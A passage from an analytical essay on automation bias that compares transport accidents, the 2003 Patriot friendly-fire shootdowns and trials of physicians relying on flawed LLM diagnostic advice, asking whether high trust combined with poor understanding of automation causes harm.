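One accident on their list closely matches the Delft claim. They attribute the 1994 crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse, which killed seven people, to "misunderstanding of autopilot mode and overconfidence in aircraft abilities".

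In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) also draw a parallel between roads and aviation. They write that neither the Tesla driver at Williston nor the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, understood how their automation would respond to its surroundings. The evidence from Williston does not establish that the driver lacked this understanding.

### What differs between types of transport

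Young and colleagues also argue against applying findings from aviation directly to driving. They describe aviation as a fairly simple environment for automation. Equations can describe how an aircraft moves, navigation aids guide it, and controllers keep it away from other traffic. Drivers share the road with pedestrians and other drivers, who may act unexpectedly. A driver who knows exactly how the automation works may therefore be unable to predict when it will encounter something it cannot handle.

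Papadimitriou and colleagues also note that pilots and ship's officers usually have more time to react than drivers, work in teams, and meet little other traffic except near airports and ports. They add that pilots, officers and train drivers receive continual training and assessment, whereas most car drivers do not.

Time probably matters most. In one driving study in the review, inexperienced drivers needed about eight seconds after taking over before they were as good at noticing latent hazards as people who had been driving all along. More experienced drivers needed four to six seconds in later studies. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of motorway traffic. Their memory of the other cars' positions stopped improving after about seven seconds of viewing, but their estimates of speed kept improving with longer videos. The Volvo test drivers had only about three seconds between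 the obstacle's reappearance and the impact.

More time to respond can make up for poor understanding. Øvergård and colleagues (2015) interviewed ship operators who had taken over successfully when automation failed. Most of them realised that something was wrong and avoided an accident by following set procedures, even when they had little idea of the overall situation. A driver with three seconds to take over has no time to go through a procedure. The interviews covered only successful recoveries, so we cannot tell from them how often such procedures work.

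Having several people monitor the automation helps less than it might seem to. Three pilots on Asiana 214 all missed one problem, and several officers on Royal Majesty all missed another, because they shared the same belief or relied on the same display. A second person is a useful check only if they look at different evidence or have a different idea of what should happen.

These differences affect how much harm high trust and poor understanding do together and what can prevent it. They give little reason to think that operators at sea or on rails who trust automation monitor it any better than drivers do. Nobody can yet compare the size of the effect across transport modes, because only road researchers have an established measure of takeover time.

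### The accidents compared

The table leaves out accidents where too little is known about what the operator believed, or where alcohol, drugs or the driver's own override may explain what happened. "No response" is the extreme case of a late response.

| Case | Evidence of high trust | Evidence of poor understanding | Dangerous result | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty (sea) | Strong | Strong: what the alarm could not detect | Unrecognised failure | 33 hours from the loss of signal |
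| Manawanui (sea) | Weak | Strong, but about which mode was active | Unexpected behaviour, then a late response | 3 minutes from the first failed turn |
| Asiana 214 (air) | Strong | Strong: what HOLD does | Unexpected behaviour, then a late response | 77 seconds from the change of mode |
| Cambrian line (rail) | Indirect: signallers relied on the screen | Strong: the screen could show old data | Unrecognised failure | Nearly 11 hours until a driver reported a fault |
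| Williston (road) | Strong, from behaviour | Uncertain | No response | At most 10 seconds |
| Mountain View (road) | Strong, from behaviour | Weak: the driver knew of trouble at that spot | No response | Seconds |
| San Antonio (road) | Strong, from behaviour | Weak for his duty to watch, likely for the 65 mph rule | No response | 12 seconds |

There is strong evidence of both high trust and poor understanding only in the Royal Majesty and Asiana 214 accidents. The road crashes fit the pattern less well, but this may partly be because the NTSB had testimony from the officers and pilots but not from the three drivers.

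The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than 10,000 times as long as the Williston driver to notice the problem. Most of that time was of little use, because nothing on the bridge gave them a clear reason to check until the last few hours. On the road, even a driver who becomes suspicious may have too little time left to act.

Poor understanding of automation can also be deadly when operators do not trust it at all. Young and colleagues describe the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. The pilots pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. As on Manawanui, the crew struggled against automation whose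 mode they had misunderstood.

Accident reports cannot show how often the combination of high trust and poor understanding does no harm. Many other 777 pilots had the same gap in their knowledge as Asiana's crew, and they landed safely for years.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is a useful test of the claim, because the Delft review excluded military systems. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) analyses both incidents. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a study of its operators after the shootdowns.

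In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are many more aircraft and it is easier to mistake one object for another.

When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley writes that the Army came away very pleased with the system and began to trust it more than it deserved, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned about these risks in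 a 1992 paper.

The evidence for both high trust and poor understanding in 2003 is good. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". An Army board also criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired after Patriot wrongly classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, which was an unrecognised failure in the terms of the Delft claim.

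The F-18 case was different, because commanders had become more cautious after the first shootdown. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied a launcher. They apparently wanted a second look at each target.

Then electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the units were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found nothing, and hit the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do in that mode.

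This was a mode error that led to unexpected behaviour, and it happened after the commanders had started to trust the system less. Out of caution, they had introduced a safeguard that worked only if everyone understood how standby and automatic mode interacted. Lower trust did not make up for the gap in understanding, and it may even have contributed to the accident. Without the new arrangement, the order would not have had this effect, although Patriot might still have fired at the false missile.

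Horowitz and colleagues write that people kept the final decision to fire in both incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account of the F-18 incident, in which the officer did not realise that he was making that decision. An operator can have formal authority over automation without knowing which action will trigger it.

The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and says that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He had predicted such accidents, so he had some reason to see them as confirming his views. He also reports no measurements of trust. But regardless of his broader argument, the sequence of events in the F-18 case supports the view that understanding the automation is important.

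The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. According to Hawley, training remains too short, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Studies of pilots by Casner and colleagues and by McKinney and Davis found the same problem with unscripted events.

Hawley also reports that a general asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better knowledge of the system's modes would not solve that problem. Hawley, like Bainbridge, doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system in this way.

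### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Like transport automation, Patriot acts by itself. An AI system that advises a physician only makes recommendations, so its mistakes can do harm only if a person accepts them. Skitka, in *Automation*, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not point it out, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong automated instruction or recommendation. Most of the transport cases involve omission errors, whereas accepting a wrong diagnosis is a commission error.

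In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The advice was correct in every case for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other half.

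The physicians given correct advice scored about 85% on average, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 24 percentage points lower. General training in AI evidently did not fully protect the physicians, even though they were free to ignore the advice.

The trial had no group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so it does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from correct advice raising scores in one group rather than wrong advice lowering them in the other. The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often a particular model makes mistakes. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers, but physicians might also check its answers less, as people did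 with highly reliable automation in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments.

The trial raises the question of what counts as understanding in the Delft claim. The physicians knew that such models make mistakes, but not which answers were wrong. To find out, they had to work through the case themselves, which takes away much of the benefit of advice. The Volvo drivers who had taken a class about their car's limits were in a similar position.

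More specific knowledge may work better. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. They write that an amateur won because he trusted his programs more than stronger players did, but had also practised with them to learn their weaknesses. He used three laptops that each gave a separate recommendation, so he could compare their answers. His approach combined high trust with good understanding, but this is only an anecdote, and chess involves no physical danger.

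A second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six cases with or without a prompt meant to make them check doubtful advice more carefully. According to DecenTrialz's registry entry of the same title, the prompt combined information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

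In Lee and See's terms, the accuracy figure is for calibrating trust to the system's average performance, and the colours are for specificity. The colours can help only if they usually identify the doubtful answers correctly. A reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis gives a physician one more reason to accept it, much as the green flags on their screen did for the Cambrian signallers.
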